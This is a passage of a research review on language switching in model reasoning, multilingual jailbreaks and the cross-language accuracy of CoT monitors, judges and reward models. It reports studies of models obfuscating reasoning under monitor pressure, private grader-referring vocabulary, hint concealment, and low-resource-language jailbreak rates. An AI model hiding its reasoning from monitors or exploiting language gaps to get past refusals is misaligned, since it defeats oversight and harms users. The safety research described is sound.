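Experiments that penalise particular words in a model's reasoning come closer to the mechanism, because the reward penalises one form of a statement but not others. However, the published word-penalty experiments were in English, and the models did not switch to another natural language in their reasoning.

The main study, *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025), found that models stopped using the penalised strings but went on solving the task in the same way. This supports each step of the argument within a single language. *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?* (2025) reports the early experiments behind that study, in which only one of three runs with the final settings both solved the task and avoided the penalty. The researchers identify exploration as the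 bottleneck, since training can't reinforce a substitute that the model never tries.

*Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* (2025) reports the clearest negative result. A model with 1.5 billion parameters was rewarded for correct answers and for reasoning that a judge model couldn't follow. In about 4,000 training steps, it never developed a style that was both unreadable and useful. The experiment covered few training settings, and a larger model might succeed.

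Pressure on the final output can also change the reasoning. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* (2025) found that penalising a word only in the final output made it rarer in the reasoning too. This is one of the better-controlled results, because runs without the penalty did not show the effect. A follow-up, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, gives two explanations. A model trained to write safe-looking outputs may generalise the habit to all its text, and safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking output more likely, so training reinforces both. *Learned chain of thought obfuscation generalises* reports that the effects of training against a monitor carried over to tasks outside the training set, although its graphs show only the clearest of four runs.

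These experiments used small models and artificial tasks. In one part of the research note, the task was impossible to solve honestly, so cheating was the only way to earn the reward. The pass rate was also lower when a judge model penalised the output, at 82.6% against 93.8% with no penalty. One longer run reached 87%, so part of that gap may close with more training.

Exploration is probably more likely to lead a model to a second language than to a private code, because the model would have to develop the code, whereas a bilingual model has already learned Chinese from billions of words and can reason in it immediately. An English synonym is usually even easier to find. A model would have more reason to switch languages if the check covered English thoroughly, including synonyms and paraphrases, and covered Chinese hardly at all. The word-penalty experiments don't test that combination.

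Pressure on reasoning text also occurs outside toy experiments. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* criticises the company for letting it happen more than once. It warns that the resulting reasoning could mislead people about how well aligned the models are. Reasoning written entirely in English could mislead them in this way.

### Private vocabulary

A model's text can also become harder to read while staying in English. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined copies of a model saved during part of the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. They used test scenarios from Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception, to look for reasoning about how a task might be graded or monitored.

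Words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare early in this training but became more common, and a growing share of their uses referred to graders or overseers outside the scenario. OpenAI needed extensive manual review to spot them. A word list containing "reward" and "monitor" would miss "scoreboard", and adding "scoreboard" would also flag traces about basketball. A program that detects which language a trace uses would not flag these words, because they are all English.

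This vocabulary developed during training for capabilities, before any safety training, and OpenAI does not attribute it to a penalty on the reasoning. It therefore looks like drift, in which meanings shift because nothing in the reward keeps them fixed, much as the language of a trace can shift when only the answer is rewarded. The effect on a monitor may be the same as if the model had been avoiding the monitor.

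In one trace, from a scenario about falsified logs, the model speculated that "The training environment may evaluate based on presence of certain keywords". So a model can reason about the possibility of a keyword check. The trace doesn't show the model choosing different words as a result, let alone switching languages.

Researchers disagree about what causes odd reasoning text. In the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one side argues that training on outcomes makes the meanings of words drift by default, so unusually tidy English is a reason to suspect that a developer trained on the reasoning. The other side replies that o3's reasoning is much stranger than that of other companies' models, which suggests a quirk of its training. Safety training complicates both accounts. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* notes that safety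 training seems to have made the reasoning even less legible, partly through meaningless repetition, which suggests that pressure on the text can damage it without helping the model evade anything.

### Foreign words with no known cause

The most suggestive recent figures concern GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model. Apollo found that 0.55% of its reasoning tokens were in non-Latin script, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), as quoted in thezvi's *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*. That is about 34 times the rate for GPT-5, which was 0.016%. The count excludes Spanish and all other languages written in Latin script.

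Apollo found that the foreign words often made sense in place of the English ones, and that they were more common when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops. Sensible substitutions could occur with or without evasion. The association with loops is harder to explain as evasion, because a model evading a monitor should use foreign words when discussing something the monitor would penalise, and repetitive loops are unlikely to contain such discussion. Apollo also reports no comparison between training with a monitor and training without one.

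Nobody appears to have documented a model switching natural languages because a monitor was reading its text, and no published experiment seems to have tested for this.

### A comparison that would settle it

The experiment would train copies of one bilingual model on the same problems, with the same reward for right answers. One group would have no check on its reasoning, a second would have an English-only check, and a third would have a multilingual check that gives the same verdicts as the English-only one on English text. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) already compares training on one task with and without a monitor term in the reward, but varying which languages the monitor reads would be new.

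| If this is true | English-only check, compared with none | Multilingual check, compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| Switching is only a by-product | No change | No change |
| Models switch because it lowers detection | More switching | No change |
| Any penalty disrupts the model's writing | More switching | More switching |
| The check treats foreign text as suspicious | Depends on the check | Less switching |

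The check should penalise something harmless that the solution needs, such as naming a particular intermediate result. If the solution didn't need it, the model could avoid the penalty by leaving it out instead of switching languages. Before training, researchers should confirm that the model sometimes writes that step in its other language. If it never does, a short round of training on the same mixed-language examples would give every group the same starting point.

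Another group should receive penalties at random, as often as the English-only check imposes them. Penalties add noise to the reward and weaken the signal from right answers, so this group would show how much switching these effects cause on their own.

The formula for the average advantage allows a sharper test. Researchers can measure accuracy and flag rates in both languages beforehand and calculate the penalty above which switching should increase the average reward (0.25 in the made-up example). If switching stays flat at a penalty of 0.1 but rises at 0.5 only under the English-only check, the by-product view doesn't obviously explain the result. Accuracy should also fall as switching rises, because the model would be using its weaker language more often.

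After a program counts the switches, bilingual readers would check whether the switched passages contain the penalised statement or only stock phrases. The researchers would also need monitors that were not used in training, to test whether the switching defeats those too. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), for example, evaluates the finished model with three monitors that are separate from its training judge.

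One run per group would not be enough because the word-penalty runs varied so much. Suppose switching became common in a third of the runs with an English-only check and in none of the others. With 20 runs per group, the experiment would have about an 85% chance of finding a difference at the usual 5% significance level. That many runs would be practical for a model with a few billion parameters. But small models may also be the least able to learn that switching increases reward, so if they stayed in English, the experiment would have to be repeated on a larger model.

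## Switching as a gap in safety training for smaller languages

A model that refuses a harmful request in English sometimes complies when the user switches to isiZulu. The simplest explanation is that developers wrote most of their safety examples in English and built most of their filters for it, so both work less well in languages with little data. If so, the weakness is an ordinary gap in training, and more data should close it.

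### Skills in many languages, refusal in few

A model learns languages and learns to refuse at different stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text in many languages, and much of what it learns in one language carries over to others. For example, a model trained on text about a medicine only in English can often answer a question about it in Swahili. The model learns to refuse later, from far fewer examples, where training rewards it for declining harmful requests.

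Training on English refusals strengthens the features inside a model that predict when to refuse. These features track both the request's meaning and its English wording. The more refusal depends on the wording, the less it carries over to other languages. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, call this mismatched generalization, in which a model's skills extend to a language but its safety training doesn't. Measurements inside models fit this account. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that harmful prompts in four African languages mostly kept less than 10% of the English refusal signal. However, *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that models can separate harmful from harmless prompts even in languages where they fail to refuse.

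Having little pretraining text in a language can also limit how much safety training achieves in it. *LSR* (2026), which introduces a safety benchmark for West African languages, cites an earlier finding that training on human preferences cut harmful output by about 45% in high-resource languages but only 20% in low-resource ones. This limit is hard to remove, because a developer can commission a few thousand refusals in Igbo fairly cheaply but can't commission the far larger amount of Igbo text that pretraining needs.

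### GPT-4 in 2023

In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies and traced the problem to Yong and colleagues' tests of GPT-4. According to the review, translating harmful requests into low-resource languages got past the model's safety training 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages.

The two figures don't measure the same thing. The 79% counts a request as successful if it worked in any of four low-resource languages, whereas the 15% is a ceiling for single languages. Yong and colleagues used 520 harmful instructions and 12 languages, four at each level of resources, and people labelled every reply. Averaging their results over the languages in each group gives a fairer comparison:

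| Language of the request | Answered | Refused | Unclear reply | Refused, among clear replies | Answered in at least one of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0% | 99% | – |
| High-resource | 3.4% | 95.2% | 1.4% | 97% | 11.0% |
| Medium-resource | 8.3% | 88.7% | 3.1% | 91% | 21.9% |
| Low-resource | 35.2% | 21.3% | 43.5% | 38% | 79.0% |

For a single language, the success rate is 35% compared with 3%, so the effect is real and large. But much of the 79% comes from having four tries. If success in each low-resource language had been independent of the others, at least one of the four would have worked 84% of the time.

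In the unclear replies, GPT-4 repeated itself, misread the request, or only identified the language or translated the text into English. These replies didn't help an attacker, but they weren't refusals either. Yong and colleagues acknowledge that they showed how the attack worked but not why, since OpenAI had not disclosed how GPT-4 learned these languages.

### MultiJail

*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), published the same month, supplied the test set that many later studies use. The researchers collected 315 harmful English prompts, and native speakers translated them into nine languages. Other native speakers checked a sample of the translations. The set is called MultiJail, after "jailbreak", which means getting a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The researchers sorted languages by their share of Common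 Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. Languages above 1% are high-resource, and those below 0.1% are low-resource.

They sent each prompt to ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 in two ways. The plain version imitates an ordinary user who happens not to write in English. The other adds an English instruction designed to override the model's safety training. The shares of unsafe replies were:

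| | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, plain | 0.6% | 4.3% | 11.3% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4, plain | 1.0% | 3.6% | 4.1% | 10.2% |
| ChatGPT, added instruction | 72.1% | 81.9% | 81.5% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4, added instruction | 28.3% | 40.2% | 37.1% | 44.8% |

With the plain prompts, the models are less safe in languages with fewer resources, as the coverage view predicts. With the added instruction, this difference nearly disappears, and ChatGPT did slightly better in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Deng and colleagues suggest that the instruction dominates the model's decision. When an attack already gets past refusals in English, weaker safety training in other languages can make little further difference.

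Deng and colleagues measured a 10% success rate for plain prompts in low-resource languages on GPT-4, while Yong and colleagues measured 35% on the same version of the model. The two studies used different prompts and mostly different languages, and Deng and colleagues had GPT-4 label the replies, while Yong and colleagues used people. Such a large difference on one model is a reason to be cautious about treating changes in success rates between studies as progress over time.

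### Does more data close the gap?

Deng and colleagues also tested the remedy by fine-tuning ChatGPT on 500 pairs of requests and replies. ChatGPT generated 50 of the pairs in English and translated them into the nine other languages. In 30% of the pairs, the request was unsafe and the reply explained why it was inappropriate. Fine-tuning cut ChatGPT's unsafe replies to plain prompts from 10.2% to 4.0%, averaged over those nine languages. With the added instruction, the rate fell from 80.9% to 60.0%.

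Such a large safety gain from 500 examples suggests that ChatGPT already had most of what it needed to refuse in these languages. But when the researchers raised the share of unsafe requests in the training data from none to all, average accuracy on two general multilingual tests fell from 46.7% to 35.3%. They suspect that the short, formulaic refusals contributed to the drop.

Results for SeaLLM-v2, a model built for Southeast Asia, also fit the coverage view. In the three MultiJail languages its developers had trained it on, it gave unsafe replies to an average of 4.4% of plain prompts, compared with 11.5% for ChatGPT. In the other six non-English languages it did worse than ChatGPT, at 16.6% against 9.5%. Its developers had given it both general and safety training in the three languages, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two kinds of training.

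The kind of data matters as much as the amount. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a Hindi study in which 40,000 filtered examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. In another study, a model learned to refuse by imitating a stronger one, and ambiguous training examples raised attackers' success rate by up to 16.6 percentage points. Training a model on entirely harmless text in a new language can also weaken its safety. The model becomes more capable in that language without learning to refuse in it, and the new training may disrupt refusals it had already learned. Developers who respond to thin coverage by adding only general text could therefore make the problem worse.

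Some defences are designed to work without a large safety training dataset for every language. One adds a training objective that brings a model's internal representations of the same request in different languages closer together, so that refusals learned in one language apply in others. Another identifies the small share of weights responsible for safety behaviour and edits them directly. Developers can also add multilingual guard classifiers around the model. Lemofouet and colleagues expect such methods to bring only marginal gains in languages that pretraining barely covers, and note that researchers have hardly tested them on African languages.

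Safety data translated from English also lacks harms that English speakers never wrote about. The review cites a model that, in Hausa, recommended toxic local products as safe for people. An English safety set is unlikely to mention those products, so even a perfect Hausa translation would not help.

### When a garbled request looks like a refusal

A low success rate for attackers can mean that the model refused, or that it failed to understand. If u is the share of requests the model understands well enough to answer, and r is the share of those it refuses, then

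harmful replies = u × (1 − r)

Suppose a model understands every harmful request in English and refuses 40% of them, so it gives harmful replies to 60%. In a smaller language, it understands 60% of the machine-translated requests and refuses 20% of those, so it gives harmful replies to 48% of all the requests. The smaller language looks safer even though the model is half as likely to refuse a request it understands. If a better translation raises understanding to 90%, harmful replies rise to 72% with no change in the model.

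A model can appear safer in a smaller language because it handles that language poorly. Vicuna, an open model with no specific safety training, gave unsafe replies to 57% of MultiJail's English prompts but only 29% of those in low-resource languages. In the low-resource languages, 62% of its replies were irrelevant or incoherent, and three quarters of the rest were unsafe. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) makes the general criticism that safety tests in such languages often confuse unsafe behaviour with basic failures of grammar.

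Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, argue that poor translation has hidden weaknesses in models' safety. They tested seven commercial models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, in Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. Plain machine translation of single prompts now had little effect. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful replies to more than 10% of prompts in any language, with a high of 17.4%. English still had the lowest rate on every model, so a small gap between English and these languages probably remains.

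The improvement since 2023 is harder to measure than Marx and Dunaiski suggest. They contrast their results with a rate of 83.49% for Kiswahili on GPT-3.5, but Deng and colleagues obtained that figure with the added instruction. Without it, their Kiswahili prompts succeeded only 7.94% of the time, which is in line with the new results. Marx and Dunaiski also kept just 47 single prompts after discarding weaker translations, so their 17.4% rate represents about eight successes, and the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 31%.

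Longer conversations were far more effective, including in English, where harmful replies ranged from 53% to 84% depending on the model. With scripted, machine-translated conversations, success was lower in isiXhosa and isiZulu than in English, but these languages also produced more irrelevant and nonsensical replies. The researchers then asked native speakers to correct the opening message and continue the conversation themselves. Average success rose from 45.7% to 58.0% in isiXhosa and from 49.1% to 61.7% in isiZulu. These are increases of about 12 and 13 percentage points, or 27% and 26% in relative terms. The paper's conclusion instead gives 28.6% and 30.6%, which match neither set of figures.

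Marx and Dunaiski infer that the earlier, lower rates reflected bad translation and not strong safeguards. The nonsensical replies support them, since a model that misreads a request hasn't shown that it would refuse it. But their native speakers also adapted to what the model wrote, which the scripts could not do, and this seems to have mattered more than the translation:

- In English, which needed no translation, people raised success by 15.3 points.
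- In Afrikaans, where machine translation was already the best of the four, they raised it by 20.0 points.
- In Kiswahili, where only one person took part, the rise was 1.0 point.

With better wording, isiXhosa and isiZulu each fell about three points further behind English, which suggests that translation was not the main obstacle. Individual skill also varied widely, with success in isiZulu ranging from 29% to 79% depending on who was typing.

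Deng and colleagues made the cleaner comparison because they changed only the translation. ChatGPT gave unsafe replies to 11.15% of machine-translated prompts and 10.19% of human translations of the same prompts. This small difference suggests that translation quality isn't the critical factor everywhere. However, the averages include languages that machines translate well, so the effect could still be larger in isiXhosa.

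A tester could estimate u directly by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one of similar difficulty in the same language. If the model answers the harmless requests well but rarely completes the harmful ones, it is probably refusing. If it fails at both, the test doesn't measure safety, and a later model that is better at isiXhosa may be less safe.

### What developers measure

Recent models are much better at smaller languages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, reports an average accuracy of 94.0% on a knowledge test in 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. In the formula, u is now high in many languages where it used to be low, so safety in those languages depends much more on r.

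The same document covers refusal in far fewer languages. Anthropic tested single harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, none of which is low-resource by Deng and colleagues' definition. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer puts before a conversation), 94.67% of the model's replies gave no help with the harm, compared with 99.53% with the system prompt used on Anthropic's own chat site. Both figures exclude the additional safeguards around the released model.

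These are good results, but Anthropic pooled the seven languages. If each had equal weight, a score of 94.67% could mean about 95% in every language, or about 97% in six and 80% in the seventh. The card doesn't show that Claude is unsafe in Igbo, and refusal may well transfer better in a model that understands Igbo this well. But it also doesn't show how reliably Claude refuses harmful requests in the 35 or more languages where Anthropic measured knowledge but not refusal. Running the harmful requests in those languages and reporting each language separately would help answer that.

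### English and Chinese

The coverage view is weaker where both languages have plenty of text. In a safety report on seven leading models, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that under one attack, Grok 4.1 Fast responded safely 97% of the time in English and 3% in Chinese. Few languages have more text online than Chinese, so a shortage of pretraining data can't plausibly explain the gap.

A shortage of safety data could still explain Grok's failure in Chinese. Its developer may have written few Chinese refusals, or few that resembled this attack, and Ma and colleagues blame safety training centred on English. But developers rarely publish how much of their safety data is in each language. If the only evidence that a language lacked coverage is that the model failed in it, the explanation fits any failure. The explanation is stronger for low-resource languages, because outsiders can count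 web pages in those languages and predict the weakness before testing for it.

Safety training in individual languages may also fail to protect against text that mixes them. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study in which harmful requests that mixed languages got past GPT-3.5's safeguards 67% of the time and GPT-4's 40% of the time. A model could have ample safety data in each of two languages but hardly any that mixes them within a sentence. People in many African communities mix languages this way every day, so the gap affects ordinary users as well as attackers.

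The gap in safety training doesn't explain why a model mixes English and Chinese while solving a maths problem, since the problem contains nothing to refuse and safety training covers both languages well. QwQ-32B-Preview and Llama also drifted into English, which has the most safety training, whereas attackers choose languages that have little. Models' unequal skill across languages helps to explain those switches, but that explanation belongs to the by-product view.

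Thin coverage could still affect a model's reasoning indirectly if it left a text-based check working badly in some language, but training would favour that language only if the check imposed a penalty. Developers could easily test the coverage view's prediction for ordinary mixing, which is that adding Chinese refusals to a model's safety training should make it refuse more harmful requests in Chinese but not make it any less likely to write "undefined" in the middle of a Chinese proof.

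## How the accuracy of monitors and graders changes with language

All three views depend on how much less accurate checks are outside English. If a monitor works as well in Chinese as in English, a switch to Chinese does not weaken oversight, and a penalty from that monitor gives the model no reason to switch. Researchers have measured the drop in accuracy fairly directly for graders. For monitors, they have mostly studied the traces a monitor would read rather than how often it catches misbehaviour in them.

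### Planted hints in 13 languages

*The Fragility of Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Across Typologically Diverse Languages* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, May 2026) tested 16 models from seven families on multiple-choice questions, such as graduate-level chemistry problems, with a planted hint towards a wrong answer. In the paper's examples, the right answer is A and the hint points to C. The simple hint names C directly. The complex hint is an instruction to number the options A = 0, B = 1, C = 2 and D = 3, then work out (K + Q) mod 4, the remainder after dividing K + Q by 4.

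When a model chose C, the researchers checked whether its reasoning honestly showed the hint's influence. On average, the reasoning hid or misstated that influence in 95.9% of cases. The rate was close to 100% for most combinations of model and language, and the researchers report the strongest failures in low-resource languages. With the complex hint, models chose C less often, but when they did, their reasoning still usually hid or misstated the hint's influence.

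In one example, Qwen3-32B ranks five chemicals correctly and arrives at A. It then turns to the hint, notes that the prompt doesn't define K or Q, sets both to 1, gets 2 and answers C.

The researchers also used a logit lens, which reads activations partway through the network as if they were its final output, to track how strongly the model favoured each answer letter as it generated text. The letter C often became dominant within the first 15% of the text. If the answer is already fixed by then, the rest of the trace is a justification and gives a monitor little information about the real cause.

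A high early probability for C does not necessarily mean that the model has committed to it. The simple hint puts C in the prompt, so C's probability may rise just because the model has read it. In some runs of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, A and C competed during the trace and the model still finished with A. One could test for commitment by deleting the hint after 15% of the trace and checking whether the model still answers C.

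### How much the 95.9% shows

An average this close to 100% makes an effect of language hard to see. If the rate were 94% in English and 98% in Swahili, the gap would be only four points, even though English traces would be honest three times as often. A test that English traces passed about half the time would show differences between languages much more clearly.

The complex hint is also ambiguous. If the numbering continues through the alphabet from A = 0, K is 10 and Q is 16. Their sum is 26, and 26 mod 4 is 2, which gives C. If the numbering starts from A = 1, the sum is 28, and 28 mod 4 is 0, which gives A. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried four readings, got C twice, A once and D once, and submitted C. Onyame and colleagues count this as deceptive because the model kept the readings that matched the hint. The reasoning is certainly bad, but anyone who reads the trace can see that the hint determined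 the answer.

They attribute 67% of failures to invented procedures like this one, in which the model mentions the hint openly. If that share covers all the failures, traces that never mention the hint make up at most 95.9% × 33%, or about 32%, of the answers that followed it. A monitor looking for signs that the hint mattered could catch many of the traces that do mention it. A program could easily catch some of the rest by comparing the answer chosen in the reasoning with the final output. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B called the hint nonsense in its reasoning and settled on A, but its final output gave C.

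Hint tests in general have trouble showing that the hint caused a particular answer, because the model might have given that answer anyway. This can make low-resource languages look worse than they are. Take a made-up model that always admits to using a hint, but makes more mistakes in one language than in English:

| | English | Low-resource language |
|---|---|---|
| Answers C without the hint | 5% | 25% |
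| Answers C with the hint | 50% | 50% |
| Extra C answers caused by the hint | 45% | 25% |
| Share of C answers that don't mention the hint | 10% | 50% |

This model never conceals anything, but it sometimes gets the chemistry wrong and chooses C without being influenced by the hint. A tester who assumes that the hint caused every C would wrongly conclude that the model was hiding the hint, and would do so five times as often in the second language. Testers can reduce this error by sampling each question many times with and without the hint, and keeping only questions where the hint makes a large difference. That can leave few questions, and a different set for each model and language.

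The complex hint may be especially prone to this error. Dhoot tested 11 models from six families in *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*. The models followed simple hints well above the baseline rate without mentioning them, but followed hints that required computation at close to the baseline rate. If the models in the multilingual study behaved similarly, they would have given many of their C answers under the complex hint even without it. Dhoot also found that how often a model follows hints doesn't correlate with how often it conceals them, so reporting both rates for each language would be more informative than reporting only one.

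Even a perfect hint test would measure the trace rather than the monitor's accuracy. A monitor may catch a model deleting tests even if the model misstates its reasons, and it may miss an explicit admission in a language it reads poorly. The hint study also has no false-alarm rates, so it can't be used to calculate the detection gap defined earlier.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* assigns, by assumption, a legibility score of 0 to any trace that leaves the language of the prompt, including an English trace for a Chinese question. The rationale is that a monitor should flag unexpected switching as an anomaly, though the paper accepts that this rule may fail on tasks such as translation. The rule is useful for spotting switches, but it gives the same score whether or not monitors can read the switched text, so it doesn't show how their accuracy changes with language.

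### Swapping traces between languages

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied how the content of traces changes with language. They started a model's reasoning with a sentence in the language of the question, which usually kept the rest in that language. They then gave the model a question in one language with a trace it had written for the same question in another, and had it answer immediately. For R1-Qwen-14B, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the percentages of school maths problems answered correctly were:

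| Language of the question | English trace | Chinese trace | Telugu trace | Swahili trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86 | 87 | 41 | 33 |
| Chinese | 86 | 87 | 40 | 34 |
| Telugu | 85 | 87 | 38 | 28 |
| Swahili | 85 | 87 | 37 | 26 |

The language of the question has little effect on accuracy once the model has a good reasoning trace. Accuracy on Telugu questions rises from 38% to 87% with a Chinese trace, and accuracy on Chinese questions falls from 87% to 40% with a Telugu trace.

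The model might read Telugu badly, so the researchers also translated the traces into English before inserting them. They say this usually helped for both Swahili and Telugu, but their figures support that only for Swahili, where accuracy rose slightly or stayed level. For Telugu, accuracy fell in ten of the eleven question languages, usually by three or four points, though changes of that size don't mean much with 250 problems. Translation left accuracy far below 87% for both languages, so most of the weakness was in the reasoning itself.

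A monitor's accuracy is hard to compare across languages when the model writes different traces in each one. If a monitor catches less misbehaviour in traces written in Telugu than in traces written in English, it may read Telugu badly, or the Telugu traces may be so muddled that they would be hard to follow even in English translation. A fair test of the monitor needs the same traces in both languages.

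### Whether the model uses what it writes

A trace is more useful to a monitor if the model's answer depends on it. To test this, Zhao and colleagues changed a number in the last sentence of each trace and counted how often the model's answer matched the wrong number:

| Model | English | Average of ten other languages | Range of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 56% | 59% | 46–71% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 26% | 53% | 28–63% |
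| R1-Qwen-32B | 12% | 53% | 40–61% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 52% | 49% | 33–65% |
| R1-Llama-70B | 24% | 37% | 7–56% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 6% | 3–10% |

The researchers conclude that models rely on their traces more outside English. The two larger R1-Qwen models clearly show this pattern, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama does not. The 70-billion-parameter Llama copied the error least in Chinese, at 7%. Qwen3 hardly ever copied it in any language, and the researchers suspect that the problems were in its training data and it had memorized the answers.

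Memory also matters in Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, who compared questions that mostly need knowledge with questions that mostly need calculation or logic. They replaced one word in the trace with its opposite and measured how far the probability of the original answer fell. The average effect has two parts:

average effect = share of answers affected × average size of the effect when there is one

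On knowledge questions, the share rose from 4% in English to 35% in Yoruba, while the size did not change significantly. On calculation and logic questions, the average effect was about the same across languages. The proposed explanation is that a model can often recall a fact in English and ignore a mistake in its notes, but in Yoruba it can recall less and has to use the notes. Calculation requires the notes in every language.

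The explanation is plausible, but the Yoruba evidence is limited. The four models had 4 to 8 billion parameters and produced a valid trace and answer for only 35% of Yoruba questions, compared with 97% in English. The model that inserted the mistakes also made messier edits in some languages. When the researchers kept only clean one-word edits, the difference between the two kinds of question halved and was no longer statistically significant.

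Resck and colleagues suggest that monitoring may be most informative in lower-resource languages, where developers test it least. This doesn't contradict the hint study, because a trace can determine the answer without mentioning the hint that shaped the trace. But the extra information is useful only to a monitor that can read Yoruba, and Resck and colleagues didn't test one.

### Judges that change their verdict

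For graders, researchers have run the natural experiment of showing a judge model the same answer in several languages. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, did this with five models, five tasks and 25 languages in total. They report an average Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

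A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, so 0.3 sounds terrible. However, kappa behaves oddly when nearly all verdicts are the same. If a judge says "correct" with probability p, chance agreement is p² + (1 − p)². Every answer in the study was in fact correct, so p is the judge's accuracy, and one can work backwards to how often its verdicts in two languages agree:

| Judge and task | Accuracy | Kappa | Agreement between two languages |
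|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, questions about a text | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% |
| GPT-4o, maths | 85.0% | 0.24 | 80% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6% | 0.54 | 79% |
| Llama-3.3, translation | 53.6% | 0.15 | 58% |

GPT-3.5 has the lowest kappa in the table but by far the highest agreement. The low average kappa therefore exaggerates the inconsistency between languages on some tasks. Other tasks do show real inconsistency. For example, GPT-4o gives different verdicts on the same maths answer in about one in five language pairs.

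Verdicts in European languages agreed with the English verdict more closely than verdicts in languages such as Arabic and Telugu did. On questions about a text, kappa between English and either Spanish or German ranged from 0.30 to 0.61. Neither a larger model nor multilingual training reliably improved agreement.

Fu and Liu showed the judges only correct answers, so a judge that accepted everything would have scored 100% in every language. Their study measures how often judges reject good answers but not how often they accept bad ones, which matters more when a model is looking for errors to exploit.

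Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) reports both for one judge on six datasets. The judge was most consistent, with a kappa of 0.55, on a dataset where its accuracy was only 56%. On the dataset where it was most accurate, at 74%, its kappa was 0.24.

Many researchers use LLM judges in languages where nobody has checked them. In *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Doğruöz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 33 papers and found that 23 compared the judge with people or known answers in at least one language, sometimes only English. One team built a judge of dialogue for five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English, where it was least likely to fail. The survey also cites an earlier study of nine languages in which GPT-4 tended to give the higher score when human raters disagreed. This tendency was strongest in lower-resource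 languages and those with non-Latin scripts.

### Reward models that are more generous outside English

A reward model gives each response a score, and developers usually test it on pairs of responses by counting how often it scores the better one higher. M-RewardBench, from 2024, extended such a test from English to 22 more languages. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) used this data to examine the scores themselves as well as the ranking. The table averages the paper's results for four reward models. The last column is a standardised score for the worse response in each safety pair, and a higher number means more generous scoring.

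| Language | Right ranking, chat | Right ranking, safety | Score of the worse safety response |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95.5% | 92.0% | −2.15 |
| German | 91.5% | 87.5% | −1.54 |
| Chinese | 87.8% | 84.0% | −2.03 |
| Ukrainian | 88.3% | 83.0% | −1.21 |
| Hindi | 84.8% | 82.5% | −1.02 |
| Hebrew | 77.3% | 81.8% | −1.02 |

The same bad response tends to score higher in languages with less text online, so a developer who uses one threshold for every language will accept more bad responses in those languages. With the threshold at the median score, one reward model accepted 23% of the worse safety responses in English and 67% in Ukrainian. One of these responses, which accepts the premise of a loaded question about free speech, scored −4.51 in English and was rejected, but scored +3.57 in Ukrainian and was accepted.

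Two newer judge models showed the same pattern. On the safety data, acceptance rates differed between languages by up to 20 percentage points for GPT-4.1-mini and up to 33 for Qwen3-32B.

Outside English, the graders seem both to give higher scores and to be worse at telling good responses from bad. Zhou and colleagues argue that tests on pairs hide the higher scores because ranking stays accurate in every language. This is only partly right, because correct rankings on safety in the table fall by almost ten points from English to Hindi, and one reward model fell from 97% on English chat to 56% on Hebrew. A separate threshold for each language corrects only the higher scores. When the researchers subtracted each language's average offset, the gap in acceptance rates shrank by 60.9% on average but did not close.

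The researchers measured how unpredictable each text was for the model underlying the grader. Languages with less predictable text got higher scores (a rank correlation of 0.81), but within a single language, less predictable chat responses mostly scored lower. Language also affected scores even after the researchers controlled for predictability, so predictability can't be the whole explanation for the differences between languages.

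These results matter for the view that models switch languages in response to pressure. A model can gain by writing in Hindi if its grader scores bad responses higher in that language. Zhou and colleagues warn that training could exploit this, but they didn't train a model to test it. They also kept each prompt and response in the same language, so the scores don't show how graders would score a Hindi answer to an English prompt. On safety, the four graders are on average nearly as strict in Chinese as in English, and two are stricter in Chinese, so pressure from these graders would do little to explain a switch from English to Chinese.

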